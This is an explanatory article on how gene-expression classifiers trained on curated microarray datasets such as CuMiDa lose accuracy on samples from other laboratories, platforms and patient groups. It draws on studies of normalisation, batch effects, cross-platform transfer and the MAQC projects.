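# How clinical classifiers trained on curated microarray data perform on samples from other laboratories, platforms and patient groups

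## What is a gene-expression classifier, and what does curation do to its data?

A gene-expression classifier is a statistical model that uses the activity of many genes in a patient's sample to predict a class, such as tumour or normal, or a risk, such as the chance of a relapse. To use a gene, a cell copies it into messenger RNA (mRNA), so the number of copies in a tissue sample is a rough measure of how active that gene is. Many of these classifiers were trained on data from microarrays, which are chips that carry thousands of short DNA probes. Each probe glows more brightly when the sample contains more RNA from the gene it matches. Feltes, Chandelier and colleagues (2019) trace the practice back to 1999 in *CuMiDa*, their paper on a database of cancer microarrays. That year, one group classified leukaemias by their gene expression, and another did the same for tumours and normal tissue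 of the colon.

A typical training set holds a few dozen to a few hundred samples. Models fitted to the cleaned data often classify at least 90% of samples correctly. They tend to do worse on samples from another laboratory, another make of microarray or another group of patients, partly because of how gene expression is measured.

### From tissue to a row of numbers

*Microarray experiments and factors which affect their reliability* (Jaksik, Iwanaszko and colleagues, 2015) describes how a sample, such as a tumour biopsy, is prepared for an Affymetrix chip, the most widespread design. A technician first isolates the RNA from the cells and checks how far it has decayed. An enzyme then copies the mRNA into DNA, starting from the tail that most mRNA molecules carry at one end. If a molecule has broken, the copying stops at the break, and probes that match the far end of the gene glow too faintly,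 however active the gene was. To reduce this error, Affymetrix designs most of its probes to match a stretch of about 600 letters near the tail.

The next step is amplification, in which a second enzyme makes many RNA copies of the DNA and builds in biotin, a small molecule that will later hold the dye. Jaksik and colleagues think the final result depends heavily on how well and how evenly this reaction runs across samples. The technician cuts the copies into pieces of 50 to 100 letters, puts them on the chip and leaves it in an oven at 45 °C for about 16 hours. During this time the pieces stick to the probes that match them, a process called hybridisation. Washing then removes pieces that have stuck to the wrong probes, and how many it removes depends on the temperature and the salt in the buffer. A fluorescent dye attaches to the biotin, and a scanner lights the chip with a laser and records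 the brightness of every probe. Each further scan of the same chip reads 10 to 20% dimmer. Cy5, a dye common on other chips, reacts to ozone in the laboratory air, and ozone levels vary by place and time.

Two halves of one biopsy can give different numbers in two laboratories, or in the same laboratory two years apart (a batch effect). Jaksik and colleagues give no figures for the size of these differences, an omission Leonid Hanin criticized when he reviewed their article. Irizarry, Hobbs and colleagues (2003) give one example of such differences in *Exploration, normalization, and summaries of high density oligonucleotide array probe level data*. They put the same liver RNA on sets of five chips and ran each chip in a set through a different scanner. The chips from scanner 1 were generally brighter than those from scanner 5.

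Software has to remove such differences before anyone can compare patients. Irizarry and colleagues proposed a method for this, the robust multi-array average (RMA), which researchers still use. RMA first corrects for background. It treats each probe's brightness as the true signal plus a background glow from stray light and wrongly bound RNA, and replaces the brightness with an estimate of the signal. Without this step, changes in faint genes look smaller than they are. If the background is 100 units, a gene whose signal doubles from 10 to 20 appears to rise only from 110 to 120.

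Then comes quantile normalisation, which gives every sample the same overall distribution of brightness. Bolstad, Irizarry and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of normalization methods for high density oligonucleotide array data*, set out four steps. Put the samples side by side as columns. Sort each column from dimmest to brightest. Replace every value in a sorted row with the average of that row. Put each column back in its original order. Here it is for three genes and two samples (real software works on single probes, of which each gene has several):

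| Gene | Sample 1, raw | Sample 2, raw | Sample 1, normalised | Sample 2, normalised | Sample 1, log2 | Sample 2, log2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 22 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The sorted columns are 2, 6, 10 and 6, 10, 22, so the row averages are 4, 8 and 16. Both samples now contain those three values, in different orders. Gene B read 6 in both samples, but it was the middle gene in sample 1 and the dimmest in sample 2, so it becomes 8 in sample 1 and 4 in sample 2 and now counts as twice as active in sample 1. Gene C was the brightest gene in both samples, so it becomes 16 in both and the large difference between its two readings disappears.

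Quantile normalisation removes an error if the scanner made sample 2 brighter, but it erases a real biological difference if the cells in sample 2 made more RNA. Jaksik and colleagues explain that the method assumes the total amount of mRNA per cell hardly varies between samples. They note that this assumption fails in cells whose RNA production a drug has blocked, where quantile normalisation will make many genes look as if their expression had risen. Bolstad and colleagues worried that a probe at the extremes of the distribution could end up with the same value on every chip, as gene C does here, but they did not find this a problem in practice, since each gene's value draws on several probes. The method also makes the values for sample 1 depend on sample 2, so they would have been different if sample 1 had been normalised with another sample.

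The last columns hold base-2 logarithms, so each doubling of RNA adds one unit. Taking logs also makes the noise vary less with brightness. Irizarry and colleagues studied probes that measured only stray binding because of a manufacturing error. The probes' standard deviation rose from about 50 to about 5,000 as their average brightness increased, but after the log transformation it rose only 1.5-fold.

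What remains is to merge the several probes for each gene. For one gene, RMA fits

Y(i, j) = μ(i) + α(j) + error,

where Y(i, j) is the log brightness of probe j in sample i, α(j) is that probe's own stickiness and μ(i) is the gene's value in sample i. The fit uses medians, so that one bad probe cannot drag the result along. The biopsy is now a row of μ values, one for each gene on the chip, and it goes into a table with the rows of the other patients.

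### From a row to a call

A logistic classifier multiplies each value in the row by a weight, adds everything up and squeezes the total into a probability. Suppose training on earlier patients has produced these weights for the three genes:

score = −5 + 2 × A − 1 × B + 0.5 × C

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Sample 2, with the row 3, 2, 4, gets a score of 1 and a probability of cancer of 0.73. Sample 1, with 2, 3, 4, gets −2 and 0.12. If the threshold is 0.5, the classifier calls sample 2 positive and sample 1 negative. If gene A read one unit lower in sample 2, which is half the brightness, the probability would fall to 0.27 and the call would become negative. Support vector machines, random forests and neural networks combine the genes in other ways, but they use the same row of values as input.

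To judge such a classifier one needs patients whose diagnosis is already certain. Say there are eight. The four with cancer get probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four without get 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the classifier calls positive, here three of four, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of people without it whom the classifier calls negative, also three of four.
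- Accuracy is the share of all calls that are right, six of eight.
- AUC (short for area under the curve) ignores the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen control. Four cases and four controls make 16 pairs, the case scores higher in 15 of them, and the AUC is 0.94. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.
- Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and what happens. The eight probabilities add up to 4, and four people have cancer, so on average the model is well calibrated. Halve every probability and the AUC stays at 0.94, but the model now predicts two cancers where there are four. (A serious check compares predictions with outcomes at each level of risk, which takes far more than eight people.)

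Most papers report accuracy, which is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. *Evaluation of Gene Expression Classification Studies* (Novianti, Roes and Eijkemans, 2014) reviewed 48 studies of diseases other than cancer. In four of them, the classifier's accuracy was lower than the share of samples in the largest class, so always predicting that class would have been more accurate.

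These figures mean little if the model's weights were fitted to the same eight patients. Researchers usually address this with cross-validation. They split the eight patients into four pairs, fit the model on six patients, predict the two left out, and repeat until every patient has been left out once. Researchers who also use the data to choose genes or settings need nested cross-validation, which runs a second round of cross-validation inside each training portion. Of the studies that Novianti and colleagues reviewed, 29 had used nested cross-validation and 19 had not.

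In external validation, the researcher fixes the classifier's weights and threshold, then tests it on patients from another hospital who had no part in building it. Cross-validation cannot replace this test, however carefully it is done. The same laboratory processed all eight patients' samples on the same chip, so every training and test portion shares those conditions.

### Why a perfect fit is cheap

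Classifying eight patients using three genes is fairly easy. The leukaemia dataset GSE9476, which is often used to test algorithms, has 64 samples and 22,283 gene measurements for each.

To fit the training data perfectly, a model's weights must give every case a score above zero and every control a score below zero. That makes 64 conditions, one per sample, for 22,283 adjustable weights. Unless some of the rows are exact mixtures of others, infinitely many sets of weights meet every condition. This is true even if the diagnoses are shuffled at random among the 64 samples, so classifying all the training samples correctly is not evidence that a model has learned anything about leukaemia.

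In a small dataset, single genes can separate cases from controls by chance. Suppose there are six cases and six controls, and every gene on the chip is pure noise. There are 924 ways to choose which six samples have the highest readings for a gene, and two of them separate the classes perfectly, with either all the cases or all the controls on top. Each gene therefore has a 2 in 924 chance of a perfect separation. On a chip with 22,283 genes, about 48 would look like perfect markers of the disease, and on one with 54,675, about 118 would. Testing on held-out patients exposes these false markers, provided that nobody used those patients when choosing the genes.

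### What curation removes

CuMiDa, the Curated Microarray Database, is a collection of datasets of roughly this size. Feltes and colleagues built it because people who develop algorithms kept reusing a few old datasets, and each group processed the raw data in its own way. A review of gene-selection methods published between 2010 and 2016 had found that the five most used cancer datasets all dated from 2002 or earlier. The team went through more than 30,000 experiments in the Gene Expression Omnibus, a public archive, and kept 78 datasets covering 13 types of cancer.

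The curators excluded studies that had applied chemotherapy or gene therapy, used genetically altered cells or human tumours grown in animals, had fewer than six samples per group, or lacked raw data or a clear protocol. They then corrected the background and normalised each remaining dataset on its own, discarded any sample that did badly on at least half of a set of quality measures, and deleted probes that do not correspond to any genetic sequence. They merged or dropped classes that fell below six samples, and split any study that had used two platforms into two datasets.

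The result is a set of tidy tables, each with 12 to 357 samples and 12,621 to 54,676 measurements per sample. Each table comes with the accuracies of standard algorithms, all run at default settings in 3-fold cross-validation. Support vector machines did best, with a mean accuracy of 88% and a median of 94%. Random forests averaged 85% and single decision trees 76%, while always guessing the largest class gave 55%.

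This design suits its purpose. CuMiDa's website describes the database as made "solely for machine learning", and someone with a new algorithm mostly wants to know whether it beats older ones on the same data. If the data are cleaner than real-world data, they are cleaner for every algorithm in the comparison. Two recent papers use CuMiDa this way. *KnowsTFM* (2026), on small pretrained models for tabular data, runs its comparison on 42 of the datasets, and *Entropy Estimation* uses the published accuracies as the baseline for its own method to beat.

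A clinic, however, needs to know how often the classifier will be right about the next patient, and curation makes the benchmark accuracy a less reliable estimate of that. It removed poor-quality samples, which hospitals will still receive, along with studies of treated patients and some rare classes. The data were also normalised before cross-validation, so the samples in each test portion influenced the scale of the training portion. In the supplied benchmarks, no classifier is trained on one dataset and tested on another, even where CuMiDa holds several for the same cancer. An accuracy of 94% in one of these tables therefore describes performance on new samples from the same study, cleaned in the same way. Accuracy may be similar elsewhere, but the benchmark does not test this.

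### Two recent scores

Some papers go from reporting accuracy on curated data to suggesting clinical benefits. In *An efficient leukemia prediction method using machine learning and deep learning*, Ilyas, Ramzan and colleagues (2025) selected 25 of the 22,283 genes in the CuMiDa version of GSE9476 and reported 100% accuracy with an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, although the genes do not form one. They suggest that the approach could lead to more accurate diagnosis and better treatment.

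The test set was 40% of the 64 samples, or 26, so each sample is worth almost four percentage points. The network classified all 26 correctly, and the support vector machine, at 96%, missed one. A classifier with a true accuracy of 89% would still get all 26 right about one time in twenty. The network was also perfect in 5-fold cross-validation, which adds a little evidence, but this used the same 64 samples. There was no external test.

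Four of the five classes that Ilyas and colleagues describe as types of leukaemia are healthy cells: bone marrow, blood, and stem cells from two sources. The archive entry, as OmicsDI's *Transcription profiling of human hematopoietic cells from 38 healthy donors* reproduces it, lists 26 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and 38 healthy people. The classifier therefore mostly learned to tell one normal tissue from another. It never had to separate acute myeloid leukaemia from other leukaemias, which is the sort of distinction a doctor would want. All the samples also came from one laboratory in Seattle and one type of chip, according to *A systems biology approach to find representative genes in Acute Myeloid Leukemia*. High scores are common on tasks like this. Novianti and colleagues cite earlier work on leukaemia in which nearly all the diagnostic classifiers were perfect, while the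 best one for predicting the course of the disease reached 78%.

Shukla, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative Transcriptomic Analysis of Breast Cancer Subtypes Using Consensus Gene Expression Modeling*, were more careful. They started from a CuMiDa breast cancer dataset of 151 samples, removed 31 that came from cell lines, and trained on the remaining 120 to recognise four tumour subtypes and normal tissue. They chose genes using only the training portions of a nested cross-validation, and their best model, which combines three others, reached 96.7% accuracy. They also tested it on samples from a separate study, which most such papers do not do. Its accuracy was 94.2% on 428 samples from METABRIC, a study of about 2,000 breast tumours.

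A loss of only 2.5 points would be very good news, and the paper deserves credit for the external test. But the internal accuracy of 96.7% looks doubtful. Overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, weighted by class size, and the paper's values for the five classes give about 94%. The task also favours the method, because gene expression defines these subtypes. Predicting which patients will relapse would be harder.

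The bigger reservation is that, before applying the model, Shukla and colleagues normalised the METABRIC data and harmonised them with the training platform by a procedure they do not name. If that procedure used all 428 samples together, the 94.2% applies to a hospital with hundreds of new patients' samples to adjust at once, and a doctor with one biopsy could not rely on it.

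## What differs in a sample from another laboratory or platform?

A new laboratory or platform can change a sample's values in three ways. An additive shift moves every gene up or down by the same amount. A change of scale stretches or squeezes the differences between genes. A gene-specific change moves some genes and leaves the rest alone. Take the three-gene classifier with the score −5 + 2A − B + 0.5C, and the patient whose row was 3, 2, 4:

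| What changed | A, B, C (log2) | Probability of cancer | A, B, C standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 2, 4 | 0.73 | 0, −1, 1 |
| Every gene reads one unit lower | 2, 1, 3 | 0.38 | 0, −1, 1 |
| Differences between genes halve | 3, 2.5, 3.5 | 0.56 | 0, −1, 1 |
| Gene A alone reads one unit lower | 2, 2, 4 | 0.27 | −0.6, −0.6, 1.2 |

The last column shows each value minus the row's mean, divided by the row's standard deviation. Standardising in this way restores the original pattern after a shift or a change of scale, so a classifier trained on standardised values would give the same answer in the first three rows. Standardising cannot repair the last row, because one patient's data are not enough to identify gene A as the one that is wrong.

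A scanner that doubles every brightness causes a shift of one unit, while leftover background glow changes the scale, mostly among faint genes.

### From the operating theatre to the scanner

After a surgeon removes tissue, its cells run out of oxygen, and some genes become more active while others shut down. In *The effect of cold ischemia time on hypoxia, EMT, and apoptosis pathways*, Duzowska, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) froze six pieces of healthy bowel lining from each of nine patients at set times between 0 and 60 minutes after removal. They measured a panel of genes related to cancer, lack of oxygen and cell death. No gene differed significantly at 30 minutes, six did at 45 minutes, and 44 did at an hour, 15 of them up and 29 down. The usual score for RNA quality and all 22 "housekeeping" genes used as a reference stayed the same throughout, so a laboratory relying on those two checks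 would have missed the change.

Duzowska and colleagues recommend freezing within 30 minutes, but nine patients are too few to rule out smaller changes before then. *Identification and Validation of a Potential Marker of Tissue Quality* cites earlier work in which the expression of up to 20% of genes in healthy bowel tissue changed within half an hour. Delay may also affect patients and controls differently. In *Effects of Warm Ischemic Time on Gene Expression Profiling*, RNA decayed more in bowel tumours than in the normal tissue beside them.

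RNA decay also affects some genes more than others. A break in the RNA weakens the signal from probes beyond it, so the loss depends on where each platform places its probes along the gene. The loss is much worse in tissue preserved in formalin and paraffin, which is how most hospitals store biopsies, whereas most microarray studies used frozen tissue. Formalin breaks RNA into short pieces and chemically alters its bases, which also makes copying the RNA harder.

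A new lot of enzyme or dye changes the yield of the reactions, and one technician may wash the chips longer than another. Few studies record these details, so analysts usually have only the processing date as a proxy. The combined effect of a laboratory's practices is easier to measure. McCall, Murakami and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing affymetrix GeneChip microarray quality*, compared 4,456 arrays from 120 studies and found that data quality varied over four times as much between laboratories as between types of tissue.

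To see which steps matter most, Kitchen, Sabine and colleagues (2011), in *Relative impact of key sources of systematic noise in Affymetrix and Illumina*, ran repeated samples of two breast cell lines, one cancerous and one not, and divided up the total spread in the readings:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Separate extractions from the same cell line | 40.6% |
| Amplification and labelling | 13.9% |
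| Array and scanner | 20.7% |
| Unexplained | 15.2% |
| Difference between the two cell lines | 9.6% |

These averages cover all probe sets, including the many whose genes hardly differ between the two lines, so a classifier that uses only the most informative genes would be less affected by the noise. But the largest share of the noise enters before the RNA reaches a chip, so using the same scanner as the training laboratory will not remove it. Probes with few G and C bases also varied more from batch to batch than others.

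### What the platform adds

RMA corrects for how strongly individual probes bind, but only by comparing a gene's probes with one another. If all of them bind strongly, the gene's reading is still high. This does no harm while every sample is on the same type of chip, because the classifier's weights and threshold were fitted to such readings. Another manufacturer's chip uses different probes for the same gene, and they bind with different strength. The same biopsy might then give a reading of 7 for a gene on the first chip and 10 on the second, while for the next gene the second chip might give the lower reading.

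Subtracting the log readings of two samples measured on the same type of chip cancels the effect of how strongly each probe binds RNA. This leaves the log of the fold change, the ratio between the two amounts of RNA. Fold changes are therefore much more consistent across platforms than single readings are.

Some probe errors do not cancel as completely. *Correcting positional correlations in Affymetrix® Genome Chips* lists several that earlier work had found, including correlated readings from probes that contain runs of guanine (G).

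Saturation shrinks the measured differences between strong signals. When most copies of a probe already hold RNA, more RNA adds little light, and a typical scanner cannot record a brightness above 65,535. If a gene's true signal rises from 20,000 to 80,000, the log2 difference should be 2, but the recorded difference is 1.7.

Two-colour chips measure a different quantity from one-colour chips, such as those from Affymetrix, which measure each sample alone. On a two-colour chip, the laboratory labels the patient's RNA with one dye and a reference sample with another, and the two compete for the same probes. *On the necessity of different statistical treatment* explains that the result is the ratio between the two dyes. A log ratio of 0 means that a gene is as active in the patient's sample as in the reference, whether its signal is faint or bright. For a classifier trained on one-colour data,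 that amounts to subtracting a different number from each gene's value. Changing the reference sample changes all the ratios again, and the two dyes do not behave identically.

RNA sequencing (RNA-seq) reads millions of short fragments without using probes, and software counts how many match each gene. The count depends on the total number of fragments read and, with most methods, on the length of the gene. Sequencing covers a wider range than fluorescence, and according to *Cross-platform ultradeep transcriptomic profiling of human reference RNA samples by RNA-Seq*, its measurement noise comes directly from the random sampling of fragments. A gene with an expected count of 10,000 will typically vary by about 100 (1%), while one with an expected count of 4 will vary by about 2 (50%). A classifier that relies on genes with low counts will therefore be much less stable.

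Finally, some genes have no counterpart on the new platform. Su, Fang and colleagues (2014), in *An investigation of biomarkers derived from legacy microarray data for their utility*, tried to match the probe sets of a rat microarray to the genes in RNA-seq data from the same livers. Between 32% and 48% of the probe sets had no match, depending on which of six software pipelines processed the sequencing data. If gene A were missing for the patient in the first table and the software entered a zero, the probability of cancer would fall from 0.73 to 0.007.

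### How many genes move with the batch

In nine public datasets, between 32.1% and 99.5% of the measurements varied significantly with the date a laboratory processed the samples or the group it processed them in. The highest percentages came from DNA copy number studies. In the four gene-expression microarray datasets, the range was 50.5% to 83.8%.

A statistically significant difference can be small, so these percentages do not mean that most genes were unusable. But the differences can be large enough to determine how samples group. In one of the four studies, on bladder cancer, the normal samples still grouped perfectly by processing date after RMA normalisation.

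METABRIC, which supplied Shukla and colleagues' external test samples, has batch effects of its own. Five centres in Britain and Canada collected its tumours between 1977 and 2005, and the data are divided into a discovery set of 997 and a validation set of 995. In *The significance of molecular heterogeneity in breast cancer batch correction*, Moir, Pearce and colleagues (2024) compared three important genes between the two sets. They compared them within each of five tumour subtypes, so that a different mix of subtypes could not explain any difference.

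Before any correction, ESR1, the gene for the oestrogen receptor, differed significantly between the discovery and validation sets in four subtypes, but not in basal tumours, which express little of it. AURKA, which is linked to cell division, differed in both luminal subtypes. A fixed offset for each gene would have shifted ESR1 equally in every subtype, so the batch effect is probably more complicated. Training a classifier on the discovery set and testing it on the validation set therefore exposes it to technical differences, even though both sets come from the same study.

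### Poor arrays and wrong labels

Some arrays are of poor quality, and McCall and colleagues tested how much these harm prediction, using breast cancer data from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The task was to predict which patients would have no tumour left after chemotherapy. They put back 14 arrays that earlier researchers had rejected, which gave 96 training samples and 51 test samples, and fitted a classifier. They then removed the poorest array, refitted the classifier and predicted again, repeating these steps 50 times. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect predictions, and is harder to inflate than accuracy when one class is much larger than the other.

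Removing the poorest-quality arrays generally improved prediction, but the amount of improvement depended on how the team ranked quality. The two best rankings used the share of genes the chip detected and how far an array's gene measurements were from their usual values. When the team ranked arrays by average background brightness, prediction didn't improve until they had removed at least 30 arrays.

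The experiment supports curating the training data, although 51 test patients are few for comparing several quality measures. It also gave McCall and colleagues a cut-off for poor quality: an array whose gene values are at least 25% less precise than usual. By that standard, about 10% of 22,328 public Affymetrix arrays were poor, and in 87 of 809 studies at least half were. (A few of those studies had put monkey RNA on chips designed for humans.)

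A sample can also carry the wrong patient's label, even when the array is good. Toker, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Whose sample is it anyway?*, looked for such errors using three genes whose expression indicates a person's sex. XIST is active only in females, and KDM5D and RPS4Y1 lie on the Y chromosome. Among 4,160 samples in 70 datasets, expression of these genes did not match the recorded sex in 83 samples (2%), which came from 32 datasets (46%). *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data* later covered many more platforms and estimated that 2% of human samples and 52% of studies were affected.

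Some of these cases may be typing errors in the sex column, which would not matter to a cancer classifier. But Toker and colleagues also examined four datasets that different laboratories had made from the same collection of brains. Two had mismatches, one sample in the first and five in the second, and the mismatched samples came from different people. Errors in the shared records would have caused mismatches for the same people each time, so someone had probably mixed up the samples.

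The check misses any swap between two people of the same sex. If half the patients are women, that is about half of all random swaps, so the true rate of mix-ups could be nearer 4% than 2%. However, inferring sex from gene expression is also imperfect. In *Large-scale automated detection reveals pervasive sex imbalance in biomedical research* (2026), the inferred sex matched manually assigned labels for 98% of microarray samples. The other 2% may be errors of the method, but wrong labels alone could also account for them.

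Wrong labels add noise to the training data and also distort the measured accuracy on the test set. If 2% of the diagnoses in a test set belong to the wrong patient, a perfect classifier will score about 98%.

### The same samples on two platforms

Researchers can isolate the effect of the platform by measuring the same RNA on two platforms. Fan, Shao and colleagues (2011), in *Cross-Platform Comparison of Microarray-Based Multiple-Class Prediction*, used liver RNA from 418 rats, 318 treated with chemicals and 100 untreated. They had one-colour Affymetrix arrays for all 418 rats and two-colour Agilent arrays for the 318 treated ones, with pooled RNA from the untreated rats as the reference. They matched probes between the platforms in three ways, which left between 4,860 and 9,954 shared transcripts. They trained three types of classifier to predict a liver damage score from 0 to 2 and repeated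 each analysis 500 times.

Overall accuracy carried over acceptably in both directions, as long as both datasets held ratios or both held intensities. It scored about 0.78 on the team's transfer index, which runs from 0 to 1, with values below 0.5 counted as failure. Accuracy for individual damage scores carried over less well. Classifiers trained on Agilent data did about as well on Affymetrix data, but those trained on Affymetrix data became much less accurate on Agilent data for rats with scores of 1 or 2. For many of these comparisons, the index was around 0.5 or lower. Overall accuracy did not reflect this loss, which affected the damaged livers that such a test is meant to detect.

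Su and colleagues did the same for microarrays and RNA-seq, with human patients. They had both Agilent microarray and sequencing data for 498 tumours from children with neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells. They used half the patients for training and half for validation. They standardised each sample separately, as in the first table, and trained 500 models for each task. The table shows the average accuracy of one simple method, k-nearest neighbours, which assigns a patient the class of the most similar training patients.

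| Outcome | Gene matching | Array to array | Array to RNA-seq | RNA-seq to RNA-seq | RNA-seq to array |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good or very bad course | One to one | 92.8% | 89.0% | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| Very good or very bad course | Ambiguous | 91.8% | 86.8% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| Progression, relapse or death | One to one | 72.8% | 70.6% | 69.5% | 65.5% |
| Progression, relapse or death | Ambiguous | 73.0% | 70.9% | 69.2% | 55.1% |
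| Sex | One to one | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Sex | Ambiguous | 98.2% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 79.7% |

Performance fell by zero to five points when classifiers trained on microarray data were applied to RNA-seq samples. It fell by up to 19 points when classifiers trained on RNA-seq data were applied to microarray samples, mostly where one gene corresponded to several probes or one probe to several genes. Su and colleagues conclude that microarray models can accurately classify samples measured by RNA-seq.

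That conclusion needs two qualifications. For some outcomes, the models had little predictive power to lose when the platform changed. Accuracy for predicting death was 78.6% on microarrays and 79.2% on RNA-seq, but 78% of the validation patients survived, so always predicting survival would have done about as well. For high-risk patients, the models performed close to chance on both platforms.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. Su and colleagues repeated the work on 175 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, using several methods, including support vector machines, which had the best average accuracy in CuMiDa's benchmarks. With genes matched one to one, support vector machines trained on microarrays identified a patient's sex with 98.4% accuracy on microarrays but only 71.3% on RNA-seq, even though sex is among the easiest traits to identify from gene expression. Those trained on RNA-seq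 fell from 98.6% accuracy on RNA-seq to 60.3% on microarrays. Su and colleagues attribute the difference between methods to support vector machines' greater sensitivity to exact values.

When Su and colleagues skipped the standardising step, accuracy fell sharply for most outcomes, whatever the algorithm. Much of the difference between microarray and RNA-seq data is therefore in shift and scale. The genes chosen on one platform were still useful on the other. When the researchers kept a model's genes but refitted it on data from the other platform, it usually did about as well as the original.

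### Why MAQC-I found good agreement

The MicroArray Quality Control project (MAQC), led by the US Food and Drug Administration, seems at first to contradict these results. According to *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Toxicogenomics Integrated with Environmental Sciences*, its first phase, MAQC-I, involved over 130 scientists from 51 organisations and seven microarray platforms. They measured four RNA samples. Sample A came from ten cancer cell lines, B came from human brains, and C and D were mixtures of A and B in ratios of 3:1 and 1:3. Three laboratories generally tested each platform and measured every sample five times. Results varied little within and between laboratories, and the platforms agreed well on which of thousands of genes differed in expression between A and B.

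Chen, Hsueh and colleagues (2007), in *Reproducibility of microarray data*, reanalysed 293 of these arrays, from five platforms. When they grouped the arrays by similarity, the groups separated first by platform, then by sample and then by laboratory, so brain RNA on one platform looked more like cancer RNA on the same platform than like brain RNA on another. Fold changes between two samples agreed better across platforms (median correlation 0.75 to 0.85) than readings of a single sample did (0.68 to 0.74).

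Both findings can hold because MAQC-I mainly compared fold changes, which cancel out differences in how strongly each probe binds. A classifier usually takes a single patient's readings, so those differences remain. The same is true of differences between laboratories that share a platform. Chen and colleagues found that at least 70% of genes gave different readings from one laboratory to another, but the pattern across the four samples changed for only 1% to 18% of genes, depending on the platform. Most of the laboratory effect was a fixed offset for each gene, which cancels when one laboratory measures both samples in a comparison but can move a single patient's result across a classifier's threshold.

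The MAQC-I samples were also easy to tell apart, since brain tissue and cancer cells differ in thousands of genes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world multi-center RNA-seq benchmarking study*, sent samples A and B to 45 laboratories for sequencing, along with RNA from the blood cells of two parents and their twin daughters. The differences among the family's samples are about as subtle as those between many clinical groups. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 33.0 decibels for the MAQC samples and 19.8 for the family's. When the team assessed only the family's samples and mixtures of them, data from 17 laboratories fell below its quality limit. A laboratory that passes a test on A and B may therefore still be unable to separate two subtypes of one disease.

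Using fold changes does not remove all the differences between platforms, either. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, 30% of genes showed inconsistent patterns across the five platforms, and some had a large fold change on one platform and a small one on another. *Cross-assay RNA modeling reveals cancer biomarkers*, a 2026 preprint, reports a similar problem in patients with high-grade serous carcinoma, a common and aggressive ovarian cancer. It compares microarrays, ordinary RNA-seq, single-cell RNA-seq and NanoString, a method that counts RNA molecules using coloured barcodes.

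Some of the patients gave samples both before and after chemotherapy, so each could serve as their own reference. Using the fold change between the two samples reduced the differences between patients and between assays but did not remove the platforms' biases. Microarrays and single-cell sequencing remained systematically different. Ordinary RNA-seq and NanoString were the most promising pair to combine. Models trained on those two, separately or together, predicted recurrence with a test AUC above 0.8, and the preprint reports that they also predicted it well in outside groups of patients whose samples were measured on microarrays.

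A fixed offset for each gene would have cancelled in that comparison, so something else must differ as well. One possibility is that some platforms compress differences in expression. If a platform measures a fourfold rise as twofold, comparing the sample with an earlier one from the same patient will not correct the error.

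## How much accuracy is lost in an independent study?

Su and colleagues changed only the measurement when they ran the same tumours on two platforms, but an independent study also has different patients, a different laboratory and often a different chip. How much accuracy a classifier loses in such a study depends mainly on what it predicts. Some classifiers lose almost nothing, and others do little better than guessing.

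### How MAQC-II tested its models

*The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC)-II study of common practices* (MAQC Consortium, 2010) reports on the second phase of the FDA's microarray project, which tested classifiers rather than platforms. Thirty-six teams from universities, companies and government agencies built more than 30,000 models from six datasets. Three datasets came from mice and rats exposed to chemicals, and three came from patients with breast cancer, neuroblastoma or multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

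The teams predicted 13 yes-or-no outcomes, or endpoints, coded A to M. Four of these were controls that only the project leader could identify. Two were the patients' sex, which is easy to predict, so a model that failed on it would suggest a mistake by the team. The other two were random labels, which should be impossible to predict, so a model that predicted them in new patients would suggest a leak in the test.

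Each team wrote an analysis plan, and other participants and statisticians from the FDA and industry commented on it. The team then trained its models and estimated their performance by cross-validation. Teams could not change their models after submitting them. The consortium tested the submitted models on validation data that the teams had not seen. Most of these data came from patients or animals studied later than those in the training sets, as would happen in a clinic. Afterwards the teams trained new models on the validation sets and tested them on the training sets.

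The table shows how well the original models performed on the validation data, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Each score is the median for the 17 teams that covered all 13 endpoints, and each team entered the model it thought best.

| Endpoint | Training samples | Validation samples | Median external score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, neuroblastoma | 246 | 231 | 0.97 |
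| Sex, multiple myeloma | 340 | 214 | 0.83 |
| Liver damage in rats | 214 | 204 | 0.82 |
| Oestrogen-receptor status, breast cancer | 130 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Event-free survival, neuroblastoma | 239 | 193 | 0.49 |
| Overall survival, neuroblastoma | 238 | 177 | 0.38 |
| Chemicals that cause liver cancer in rats | 216 | 201 | 0.31 |
| Response to chemotherapy, breast cancer | 130 | 100 | 0.31 |
| Chemicals that cause lung tumours in mice | 70 | 88 | 0.19 |
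| Event-free survival, multiple myeloma | 340 | 214 | 0.19 |
| Overall survival, multiple myeloma | 340 | 214 | 0.13 |
| Random labels, multiple myeloma | 340 | 214 | 0.02 |
| Random labels, neuroblastoma | 246 | 253 | −0.04 |

For receptor status, 12 errors among the 100 validation patients would give a score of about 0.75. The chemotherapy endpoint is much harder to predict. Only 15 of the 100 patients had no tumour left after treatment. A classifier that found nine of them but also wrongly flagged 18 of the other 85 would score 0.31, and two-thirds of its positive calls would be wrong.

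The choice of endpoint explained more than 65% of the variation in external scores. No other factor, including the algorithm, the number of genes and the normalisation method, explained more than 8%. Simple methods often did as well as complicated ones.

The teams' results varied widely. Excluding the random labels, the best team averaged 0.53 and the worst 0.26 on the same data. The consortium found that the top teams were mostly from industry and had years of experience, while the bottom teams were mostly graduate students or less experienced researchers. Some of the failures were probably mistakes. For example, one team scored 0.05 when predicting the sex of the myeloma patients, where the median was 0.83.

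In the sex controls, the models' predictions consistently disagreed with the recorded sex of eight neuroblastoma patients. The consortium checked the records and found that three of the eight were wrong.
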